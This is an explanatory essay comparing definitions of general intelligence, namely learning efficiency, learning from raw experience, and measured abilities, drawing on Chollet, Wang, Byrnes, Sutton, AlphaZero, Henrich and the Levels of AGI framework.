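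Chollet and Wang therefore disagree about whether intelligence requires success. Chollet's formula gives a system no credit unless it reaches the required skill, whereas a system that adjusts sensibly and fails could still be intelligent by Wang's definition. Wang's wording in *A General Theory of Intelligence* is closer to Chollet's view, because it defines intelligence as a system's ability to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

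Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept most of Wang's account but think that ability should count for more. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that his account might exclude. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely meets a problem it isn't equipped for. Their example is a bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a record of its own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something remarkable but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes magnificent symphonies but cannot reliably get dressed or fed. Crosby and Shevlin suggest that most people are fragile geniuses, since few of us could find food or build a shelter without the knowledge and technology of our societies.

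The bee is not a serious problem for the acquisition view. Its navigation resembles the engineer's IQ-test program, except that evolution produced it, and someone who denies that the program is intelligent can also deny that the bee's built-in methods are intelligent. The composer is not much of a problem for Chollet either, because a person can learn very efficiently within a narrow scope.

A human expert who has stopped learning is a harder case. A harbour pilot who knows every rock and current in her port might, after an illness, be unable to learn anything new. She would still bring in ships that nobody else could, and most people would still call her intelligent. Supporters of the acquisition view can reply that her skill comes from an intelligence she used to have. They can also say that she has kept what the psychologist Raymond Cattell called crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated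 knowledge and skill, but has lost much of her fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems.

This reply makes the view consistent, but giving it means conceding that the everyday word "intelligence" covers both, so the acquisition view is an incomplete account of what people ordinarily mean. That need not be a problem for Chollet, who wanted a target for research rather than a definition of everyday usage, but it weakens any argument that a system with broad, fixed abilities cannot be intelligent *by definition*.

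In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence"), Bouchard (2025) replies instead that a skill without the ability to adapt is not really the skill we had in mind. Bouchard argues that when we say someone can play the strategy game StarCraft II, we mean that they can also respond to tactics nobody has tried before. They may lose the first few games against a surprising opponent, but they will work out what is happening. On this account, the harbour pilot is a less clear case than she seemed. If she can still adjust to an unfamiliar ship within an hour, she has not lost all her ability to learn, and if she cannot, she is not as good a pilot as before.

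Bouchard's main evidence is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of StarCraft II. It first had to imitate a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard deliberately overestimates a human professional's practice at 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which comes to 23 years. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Bouchard expects that AlphaStar would do well in a five-game match but badly in a 100-game match spread over a month, because it did not learn from its opponents after training.

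In Chollet's terms, this comparison accounts for experience but not priors. A professional player comes to StarCraft after years of dealing with objects, maps and opponents, and Dubey and colleagues' experiment showed how heavily people can rely on such prior knowledge in a new game. The ratio of 2,500 therefore overstates how much better people are at learning itself, though by an unknown amount.

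Bouchard extends the argument to language models and concludes that artificial general intelligence has less than a one in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Part of the case was that no language model had produced a correct and original idea in any science, but language models have since done so in mathematics. The argument about speed of learning is separate and depends on how quickly these models learn after pretraining.

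### Whether learning without changing parameters counts

Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so it can learn from a user only in context or from notes saved in earlier sessions. People who broadly accept the acquisition view disagree about whether this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in a September 2026 post that AGI "learns continuously" and that current language models do not (quoted in Reece, 2026). Demis Hassabis similarly said that today's AI has a "goldfish brain", according to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, because it can look things up on the internet but what it finds doesn't change the model and is lost after the session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can talk, reason and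 learn during a conversation but starts each morning from the same point.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is necessary. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he acknowledged that models, unlike people, need trillions of words of training. But he said that trained models are very good at learning and adapting within a context of a million tokens (words or fragments of words). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, also classes in-context learning as a learning method.

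The distinction is hard to base on parameters alone. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analyses the transformer block, the unit from which language models are built. One layer of the block gathers information from the context, and another processes the result using stored weights. The paper proves that reading a context has the same effect on the block's output as removing the context and slightly changing those weights, so an observer who saw only the output could not tell which had happened.

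However, the equivalent change lasts only as long as the context, which is why *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless", in contrast to continual learning. The difference between the amnesiac model and a person is that the model's learning does not last, and written notes can partly remedy that.

Reece, a software developer, accepts Thompson's definition but not his conclusion. His coding assistant has built up seven megabytes of short text files about his work, and he finds the result "almost indistinguishable from learning". Much of the research takes a similar approach. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

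Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, objects that human memory does not work like this. A brain has no separate system for writing things down and reading them back, and its connections never stop changing, so he writes that "*The model is the memory*". People and language models do differ in this way, but the difference shows that notes are insufficient only if a general learner has to resemble a person. A patient with amnesia who successfully ran a business from a diary would still have learned something about the business, even if part of what they learned was on paper.

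Notes and context have practical limits. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that if a model records its work as screenshots, a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer use, far too little to learn a job. Ten billion would hold about eight months. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million might cover several months of experience. Lessons in the same context can also interfere with each other. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a model given several tasks in one prompt may do better or worse on one because of the others, as can also happen when a network trains on tasks in turn.

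Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sees a deeper limit. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, published in March 2026, he considers a model trained to imitate a learner whose weights change over millions of steps. After training, the model's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary internal activity, which Byrnes considers impossible. One response is that a model can also write notes to itself, such as where to look the next time a certain bug appears.

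The response is correct in principle. A computer with a fixed processor can run any learning program by writing to memory, so fixed parameters need not prevent a model from learning if it can keep unlimited notes. Experiments have to show whether training produces models that can learn a difficult new subject this way over months, and a list of reminders about bugs is only weak evidence that it does.

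Simple methods of updating a model's parameters often damage what it could already do, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports their view that forgetting is "totally curable". They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no fixed body of knowledge can be adequate for long. If they are right, a model without lasting learning will gradually become less capable, however good it was on release. That would be a practical reason to want continual learning, however we define intelligence.

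Chollet's definition does not favour either side. In his formal account, a learning system has an internal state that changes with feedback, and that state can be any string of bits. A context or a folder of notes qualifies if it counts as part of the system, along with the *harness* (the software that supplies a model with its input, memory and tools). For simplicity, he resets the state before each new task, though he says the account could be extended to lifelong learning. A model that learned quickly in context and then forgot everything could therefore get a high score.

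Wang's definition is more demanding because it requires an intelligent system to absorb new experience into its beliefs and use it in later tasks. A language model on its own does not meet this condition once a session ends. A model that keeps notes meets it to the extent that the notes improve its later work.

The time and computation spent consulting the notes may also matter. A translator who has become fluent works faster than one who looks up every word, even if their translations are identical. Chollet's formula counts information but not computation, so rereading 40 million tokens before every task would not lower a model's score. With his optional term for time or computing, a model that had absorbed the same experience into its parameters would score higher than one that reread it.

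## The view that a general learner must be able to start from raw experience

A language model that keeps notes on a new job can already read and write, because it learned both from text that people produced. Under the acquisition view, these skills are part of the model's starting point, and the question is how efficiently it learns from there. The raw-experience view requires that a general learner be able to reach that point by itself, from what it perceives and the results of its actions.

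Supporters of this view accept that a learner can have priors. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of his introduction to brain-like AI, Steven Byrnes explains starting from scratch by comparing the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to a neural network whose parameters start out random. The network's design can be simple or extremely complicated, and it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. But the network still has to learn them, so it is useless at first and improves with training.

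### From the child machine to the era of experience

Alan Turing proposed a learner of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced what is now called the Turing test. He guessed that a program able to pass the test would need no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own pace of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it. He thought it might be easier to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

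Turing expected the child machine to have a teacher rather than work everything out alone. He had taught an early version a few things, and he noticed how little information rewards and punishments carry. A pupil who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing would be punished for a great many mistakes. The teacher therefore needed other ways to communicate, such as instructions in a simple language. Turing also suggested giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as parents teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. His machine would start without language but learn one from people who already had it, which is easier than inventing one.

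Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, emphasized invention in a short essay, *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He contrasted the soft grey human brain with the teeth, claws and shells that other animals had relied on for millions of years. The brain won, he argued, because it could invent new tools. He did not specify how a machine would have to learn, but he measured intelligence by what humans had created that no other species had.

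In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems gained breadth when developers turned from games to human text, but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. A system trained to reason like the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. To find a better explanation, it would have had to make predictions, act, and see what happened. They expect agents to learn mostly this way, with rewards that come from measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer.

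They do not insist on starting from zero. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks each step.

Sutton took a stronger position in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said language models learn what a person would say, not from what happens after they act. Patel replied that children also begin by imitating. Sutton disagreed, pointing out that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. He thought researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top.

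Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people survive in harsh places by copying procedures too long for any one person to work out, such as the many steps of hunting seals in the Arctic. Sutton accepted that this may distinguish people from most animals, but considered it a small addition to learning by trial and error. His answer fits badly with Yudkowsky's argument. Squirrels also learn by trial and error but have never built a rocket, so even if language and culture are a small addition, they are responsible for most of the achievements used to show the power of human intelligence.

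Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't learn from nothing either, because evolution has already prepared their brains. He described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. The comparison is fair in that both give a learner a head start, but pretraining also provides written knowledge, such as the text of a physics book, which evolution does not.

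### The argument from human invention

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the fullest case that the human brain has an ability that language models lack. He argues that all people have basically one brain design, which must be simple enough for the genome to encode, and that little evolution separates it from the chimpanzee's. People with that design invented farming, science, computers and rockets without another species to copy from, and none of these inventions has an obvious connection to tasks on the African savannah.

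Byrnes defines general intelligence as this ability, "not knowing things, yet being able to autonomously figure them out". By this definition, a system trained on the products of human invention has not shown that it has general intelligence. For example, a language model can explain crop rotation, but it has read about the practice, unlike the first farmers.

In a reply to a reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses the example of running a restaurant. He expects the developers of a language model to collect emails and files from people who have run restaurants successfully, or to build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human restaurant owner has prepared like that. The reader had seen no important difference from human learning, since people also go to school or plan how to learn a skill. For the reader, what matters is whether the process is quick and cheap. Byrnes answers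 that it sometimes can't be, because the data may not exist. Missing data does limit training on experts' records, but a model that practises in a simulation depends on those records much less.

The argument is sound as a point about evidence. If a system has seen the answer, giving it does not show that the system could have found it. But this does not prove that the system lacks the ability. The same doubt applies to people, since almost everyone who can explain crop rotation learned about it from someone else.

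No individual invented farming, either. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so people lived without it for about 96% of their history. An examiner who watched a band of hunter-gatherers for a lifetime would almost certainly never have seen them begin to farm. Another reader disputed that farming was unconnected to earlier life, citing James C. Scott's history *Against the Grain*. Hunter-gatherers had long encouraged useful plants and burned land to attract game. If farming grew out of these practices by small improvements, each generation needed to add only a little to what it copied from the last.

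Byrnes's test for AI has the same problem. In June 2025 he wrote that AI systems were nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention, whereas humans manage such things without outside help. Readers pointed out that most people could not do this either, and work under managers who assign their tasks. They also asked whether "from scratch" should include building the knowledge and institutions that a founder relies on, which no person could recreate in time to start a company.

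A fair comparison would set one model against one person, each with access to what others have already discovered, or a population of AI agents against a human population over many generations. The argument from invention tends to compare one model with the whole human species, which holds the model to a standard no person could meet.

A learner can also show inventiveness without a blank start. If a model trained on human text produces an idea that the text does not contain, it has figured something out. The argument from invention is therefore a good reason to require new discoveries from a general learner, but a weaker reason to require that it begin without human knowledge.

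### Whether a brain needs others to learn from

Byrnes wrote in his post that if neuroscientists had a correct and complete theory of the cortex, a simulation based on it would be able to do everything a real cortex does, including making scientific discoveries and running companies. Existing simulations are toys, so he concluded that the theories behind them are wrong or incomplete. A critic in the comments thought this gave the brain too much credit, because a human brain is itself useless without some five to fifteen years of training, in which adults intervene at the right stages. The critic argued that a simulation of the correct theory would look just as useless until it had been trained in a similar way.

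The critic was right that the failure of an untrained simulation reveals little about its learning algorithm, but this does not mean that the training has to include teachers.

Byrnes answered that some people hardly need teachers. With a library or the internet, they will learn mathematics or programming to expert level, and if they get stuck they will email someone who can help. These people are good evidence that a capable learner can do without school, but not that it can do without other people's knowledge, which they still get from the library or the internet.

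The critic made this objection, adding that even the brightest self-taught children had learned to speak by imitating adults. The critic knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but of none who had grown up without human care, as feral children do. Nor did anyone invent language the way the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra invented an algorithm. Inventing it probably took centuries or millennia. An algorithm that could invent language might therefore need just as long, in a rich environment where language was useful. No one had given an AI system that chance.

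Feral children show that a human brain does not become a scientist's brain on its own. But they lacked affection and company as well as examples to copy, so their difficulties cannot show which loss caused them. The point about the origin of language is stronger. If language took many generations to develop, its existence shows what a population can do over a long time, and a single learner's failure to invent one in a few weeks of training is weak evidence that it isn't a general learner.

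Byrnes conceded that a correct theory would only make such simulations possible, and that a programmer would still have to provide a suitable environment. But he disagreed that inventing a language takes centuries, citing Nicaraguan Sign Language, a grammatical language that deaf children created among themselves without exposure to one. The critic welcomed the example and did not dispute it.

If the children did create the grammar, then a group of modern children can create one within a few decades, far less time than the critic estimated. The example does not show that one child could create a grammar alone. It also does not show whether the children relied on a general ability to learn or on a specifically human preparation for language, and a machine might have the general ability without that preparation.

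Byrnes plans to give a brain-like system access to human knowledge, although he thinks a learner with the right algorithm could manage without it, given time. He told the critic that, to raise such a system, it would probably be enough to let it move around and stack blocks in existing virtual environments and to give it free access to the internet, "especially YouTube".

Such a learner would then differ from a language model in how it uses what people say. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that a language model learns to repeat what it has seen in similar contexts, whereas a person who hears something puzzling will say "huh?" The reader who had questioned the restaurant example replied that people learn by imitation too, and that developers could add imitation to almost any other way of learning. Byrnes doubted that this would help. He argued that a person whose brain made her repeat everything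 she heard would understand less, although being able to predict what someone else would say is clearly useful.

### Raising agents in a simulation

In an earlier online discussion of how a machine might learn to speak as children do, one participant described language models such as GPT-3 as artificial versions of the brain's language areas, useful as tools to a larger mind. This participant expected a truly general system to learn language by taking part in a social world. Another had said that making agents that grow up in a simulation and learn a language from scratch was an unsolved problem. This puzzled the first participant, to whom the method seemed obvious. Researchers could simulate a child's surroundings, include adults who talk to the child and to each other, and train a powerful enough model there. The first participant thought this would take at least ten years of data, which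 a thousand volunteers might supply by giving a couple of weeks each.

The numbers are plausible. A thousand people working two 40-hour weeks would provide 80,000 hours, and a child is awake for about 50,000 hours in its first ten years. But good conversation depends on what the child has just said, so the volunteers could not reuse recordings and would have to repeat the whole process after each failed design. The participant also acknowledged that the systems of the time might learn too slowly. A simulated child that needed a thousand times as much speech as a real one would require a million volunteers.

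A good home helps a learner only if the learner takes an interest in it. In another discussion, a sceptic imagined a program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chess set, then spends the next ten years playing against itself. It grows up among loving people but learns only chess. Whoever builds a simulated child must therefore give it something like a child's interest in other people, which is a substantial prior.

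Such a child would still learn an existing language, as Turing's machine would have. Some researchers set agents the harder task of inventing one. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes a field in which several agents without any pretraining share an environment that encourages them to develop a language to communicate.

Byrnes challenged his readers to train a language model from random parameters on data without any grammatical language, and predicted that it would never produce any. One reader cited *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) as a counterexample. Its simulated agents moved around a flat space containing landmarks. Each agent had a goal, which could involve another agent, and could send symbols that had no meaning at the start. During training,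 the agents came to use specific symbols for landmarks, actions and other agents, and combined them into short instructions.

Byrnes replied that these agents have almost nothing in common with language models, since no imitation was involved. He is right, so the experiment supports his view that language can develop without anything to imitate. But the same point also weakens his challenge, because a model that only predicts its training data doesn't interact with other agents or gain anything by communicating. The proper comparison for a group of children is a group of agents that need each other's help, and such agents do develop a simple code. The code in this experiment is tiny compared with any human language, with only a few symbols for a few things.

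### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from zero

The clearest cases of machines becoming expert without human examples are in board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself.

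AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a search procedure uses these numbers to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network's parameters start out random, so the program at first plays almost at random. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search results and its estimates of the winner come closer to the actual outcome, which makes the next search stronger.

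AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games.

| Program and game | Games against itself | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | Overtook the version that beat Lee after 36 hours, and later beat it 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (larger network) | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Overtook Stockfish after 4 hours |
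| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Overtook Elmo, a champion program, in under 2 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | Overtook the version that beat Lee after 8 hours |

AlphaZero's training times look short because it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. Measured in games played, the learning was slow.

The DeepMind researchers also tested whether human examples help. They trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. It started out stronger than the self-taught network and remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours and became a much better player, which shows that pure imitation can hold a learner back.

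A system that starts by imitating humans can still surpass them. AlphaGo Master learned from human games before it played against itself, and it won sixty online games in a row against leading professionals. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but it was far stronger than any player it had imitated.

AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard sequences of Go for itself, and later settled on some that human players had not used. Human beginners learn early about the "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, but the program learned it only late in training.

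Byrnes uses AlphaZero as a model for the brain-like AI he expects. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that getting such a learner from nothing to the level of a skilled human is hard, but that making it strongly superhuman then takes very little extra work. A reader replied with figures for AlphaGo Zero, which went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best human between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. But the reader estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times as much computation, if developers chose the best network size for each stage. Byrnes may still be right that this step needs little additional research, even if it needs much more computation.

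### What the programmers built in

Marcus, who listed search among AlphaZero's built-in parts, also objected to the claim that AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go "without human knowledge". Researchers had designed the search procedure, drawing on decades of work on games, and combining it with a neural network accounted for much of the program's success. DeepMind's own measurements support him on the importance of search. Without it, the larger network's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. That put it slightly below the first AlphaGo, which had beaten a European champion in 2015.

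AlphaGo Zero's training also relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the value of the position. The programmers used this to turn each position into eight equivalent ones. AlphaZero's training could not use this method, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry.

Marcus concluded that AI researchers should study what to build in. He suggested considering candidates from developmental psychology, including ways to represent objects, places, paths and causes, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. His critique does little to weaken Byrnes's view, because Byrnes accepts built-in learning machinery and asks only that the knowledge be learned. By that standard, AlphaZero did learn chess strategy from zero.

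Learning from zero did not make AlphaZero general, though. The board games it played have exact rules, no hidden information and a clear result, so a computer can play millions of games without risk and know who won each one. Very few problems outside games are like this. A child learning to use stairs can't safely fall a million times, and a conversation has no score to learn from. The DeepMind researchers also chose each game, wrote its simulator and started a new network for it. AlphaZero shows that a network with random initial parameters can learn expert strategy without examples, but not whether the same is possible for language or farming, where the environment is much messier and there are far fewer chances to try again.

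Even within Go, learning from self-play left gaps. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a freely available program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, mainly by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring without KataGo detecting the danger. Human amateurs could easily beat the trained opponent. KataGo had played millions of games, but only against itself, and had rarely needed to defend against this plan.

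### What has followed since

MuZero no longer needed programmers to supply a simulator, and other researchers have trained small networks from scratch on Chollet's puzzles. The largest systems instead combined trial and error with human text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. The researchers rewarded correct solutions without showing the model any worked examples. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

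The "zero" in R1-Zero means something much weaker than in AlphaGo Zero. The model began with DeepSeek's network, which was pretrained on almost 15 trillion tokens of text, very probably including a lot of mathematics. It then learned, without examples, how to use that knowledge over a long chain of reasoning.

Byrnes expected that language models would not get beyond existing human knowledge, because he thought their power came almost entirely from imitation. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked whether training on checkable problems would take them further, since feedback from proof-checking software, the economy or nature can be used to reward solutions that no human has found. Language models have since gone beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, where they have produced correct and original results.

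Supporters of the raw-experience view can credit such results to trial and error, which Silver and Sutton predicted would produce them. But that would mean a learner that starts with human text can still discover things no human knew. The view remains strong as a claim about what has been shown so far. A model that produces a new proof still relies on existing language and mostly on existing mathematics, and because it learned these in pretraining, it has not shown that it could have created them.

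## The view that only abilities count, not how they were learned

Supporters of the outcome view count a system as generally intelligent if it can do enough different things well enough, wherever its abilities came from. They would judge machines as we judge people. A mathematician who proves a new theorem relies on language and mathematics that other people created, and nobody asks her to show that she could have created them herself.

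People who hold this view give three independent arguments. First, different mechanisms can produce the same ability, so nobody should insist on the human one. Second, humans do not start from scratch either, because evolution and culture supply much of what they would otherwise have to work out for themselves. Third, people credit one another with intelligence without asking how they learned.

### Different routes to the same ability

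The philosopher Ned Block rejects the view that only abilities count, but his paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains one of the best illustrations of it. He imagines that humans meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and write for their journals. Psychologists then find that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. For example, one kind of mind might reason directly with sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical notation, which takes effort but simplifies the reasoning. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

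The same goes for learning. If young Martians picked up a language overnight from a library, they would still speak it. Someone who denies this because children take several years to learn a language from their parents is treating human intelligence, the one familiar example of general intelligence, as the definition of it.

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about bodies. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Writing about their comment for the University of California, Johnson reports another of their examples. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and the fact that humans can't do this hardly counts against their intelligence.

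The argument works against the claim that intelligence must be acquired the way humans acquire it, but it doesn't show that every way of acquiring it is acceptable. It also does little to refute the raw-experience view, since a Martian might build its knowledge from experience in a way very unlike ours.

### What evolution and culture supply

In a 2025 online discussion, one participant summed up two ways of thinking about general intelligence in a pair of formulas:

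general intelligence = general learning algorithm + data

general intelligence = learning algorithm + general data

According to the first formula, people are general because of how their brains learn, and experience is just the material the brain works on. According to the second, the brain's way of learning may be fairly ordinary, and people are general because their culture gives them language, tools and techniques that suit many purposes. The participant, who offered the contrast only as a rough one, illustrated it with the Moon landing. Under the first formula, the landing shows an animal from the African savannah solving a problem far outside its ancestors' experience. Someone who prefers the second will notice that the United States needed engineers who had already built rockets for Nazi Germany, and put them in charge.

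The participant associated the first formula with Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence* and the second with Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Much of Henrich's evidence is about explorers in places where other people lived well. In 1846, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. His men had strong reason to learn to live off the land, and more than a year and a half to do so before they abandoned the ships, but they all died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for generations, using snow houses, fur clothing and elaborate methods of hunting seals. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik and survived.

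Another case is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate a fern called nardoo but left out some of the steps that the local Yandruwandha people used to make it safe. Henrich argues that the fern filled their stomachs while destroying their vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

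Learning from others can matter even to insects. Antikythera's *Generality* describes an experiment in which bumblebees had to pull a string to reach a sugary reward. Few untrained bees worked out how to do it, but many more succeeded after watching a trained bee from a distance.

Henrich's cases are good evidence that intelligent adults cannot quickly replace what a culture has discovered, even when their lives depend on it. But the sample isn't fair, because he chose expeditions that failed, and Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed in a place with little food. The cases also don't show that human learning is ordinary. The ancestors of the Netsilik had to discover their techniques, and Amundsen needed only two winters to learn enough of them to survive. Chimpanzees raised in human homes encounter much of the same culture as a child does, but they never learn to talk. Both formulas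 therefore omit the learner's ability to absorb general data, without which the data are of little use.

Still, the evidence undermines the contrast between a person who starts with nothing and a machine that starts with everything. An educated adult's abilities come from evolution, culture and individual experience. Antikythera uses reading to separate the effects of evolution from those of culture. Literate people have a small region near the underside of the brain's left temporal lobe that specialises in recognising words. Evolution can hardly have prepared it for this, because writing is only a few thousand years old and most people could not read until a few generations ago. The region must become specialised as each person learns to read.

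A language model begins with random parameters, so pretraining has to provide what a child gets from both evolution and culture. Counting every word in a model's training against it, while counting only the words a child hears, is therefore unfair because it leaves out the very long evolutionary search that produced the child's brain.

The comparison has limits, though. Assuming four characters per token, the text used to train DeepSeek's model contains roughly 80,000 times as much data as the human genome can hold by Zador's estimate. Evolution could not have passed on that much data, so most of what the model gets from it corresponds to culture, and a child absorbs a culture from far fewer words. The outcome view and the acquisition view disagree about whether that difference matters.

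### How people judge one another

Chen and colleagues point out that people judge someone's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, not by looking inside the person's head, and grow more confident as evidence accumulates. They want machines judged by the same standard. In reply to the objection that language models need far more data than children, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took one year, as quoted by Daily Nous.

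The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better. The example therefore supports the outcome view better for a particular skill than for general intelligence, which also covers tasks a person has not yet encountered. Chen and colleagues could reply that learning Go is another ability, to be tested like any other.

People sometimes care where a performance comes from. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones does this by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we stop crediting him with any skill. But a supporter of the outcome view can explain why without mentioning how Jones learned chess. Jones never had the ability, as a game against a single opponent would quickly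 show.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks that judgements about other people rely on more than behaviour. In a reply to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), he compares them to judging fruit. A quick look in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers from an unaided human are strong evidence of intelligence because we know roughly what kind of thing produced them, but the same answers from a machine are weaker evidence.

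Maudlin is right about the evidence, and his point justifies testing machines more thoroughly than people. But it doesn't show that origin is part of what intelligence is. Someone who doubts a machine's test results can also examine its internal workings.

The way a system learned can leave gaps in what it can do. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, reports on his blog that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because policy or political preference sometimes influences judges, but they leave these reasons out of the written opinions that the models learn from. One reader asked whether that made the models unintelligent or only ignorant. On the outcome view, predicting how courts will really decide is an ability, and a model that lacks it is less capable in that respect, whichever word we use.

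### Definitions that measure ability

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early statement of the outcome view. Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI and derived six principles. The first is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system need not think like a human or be conscious to count as AGI. They chose this focus partly for practical reasons, arguing that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world.

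They then defined five levels of performance for both narrow and general systems. A general system reaches a level when it performs that well on most non-physical tasks.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
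| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for writing English is people who are literate and fluent in it.

Judging capabilities instead of processes can still include judging the ability to learn. Morris and colleagues consider learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help prerequisites for generality. Their principle excludes only requirements about the mechanism. They allow that better tools for examining the inside of a network might one day justify measuring processes too.

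Nobody can apply the scheme exactly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that Morris and colleagues describe what future benchmarks should be like but don't supply a set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on their levels with a framework for evaluating systems across a range of cognitive abilities.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 coauthors, including Gary Marcus, is more specific. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which researchers developed by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how a list of sixteen broad human abilities became ten domains for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical and sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and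 split long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Tests designed for humans may not measure the same thing in a machine.

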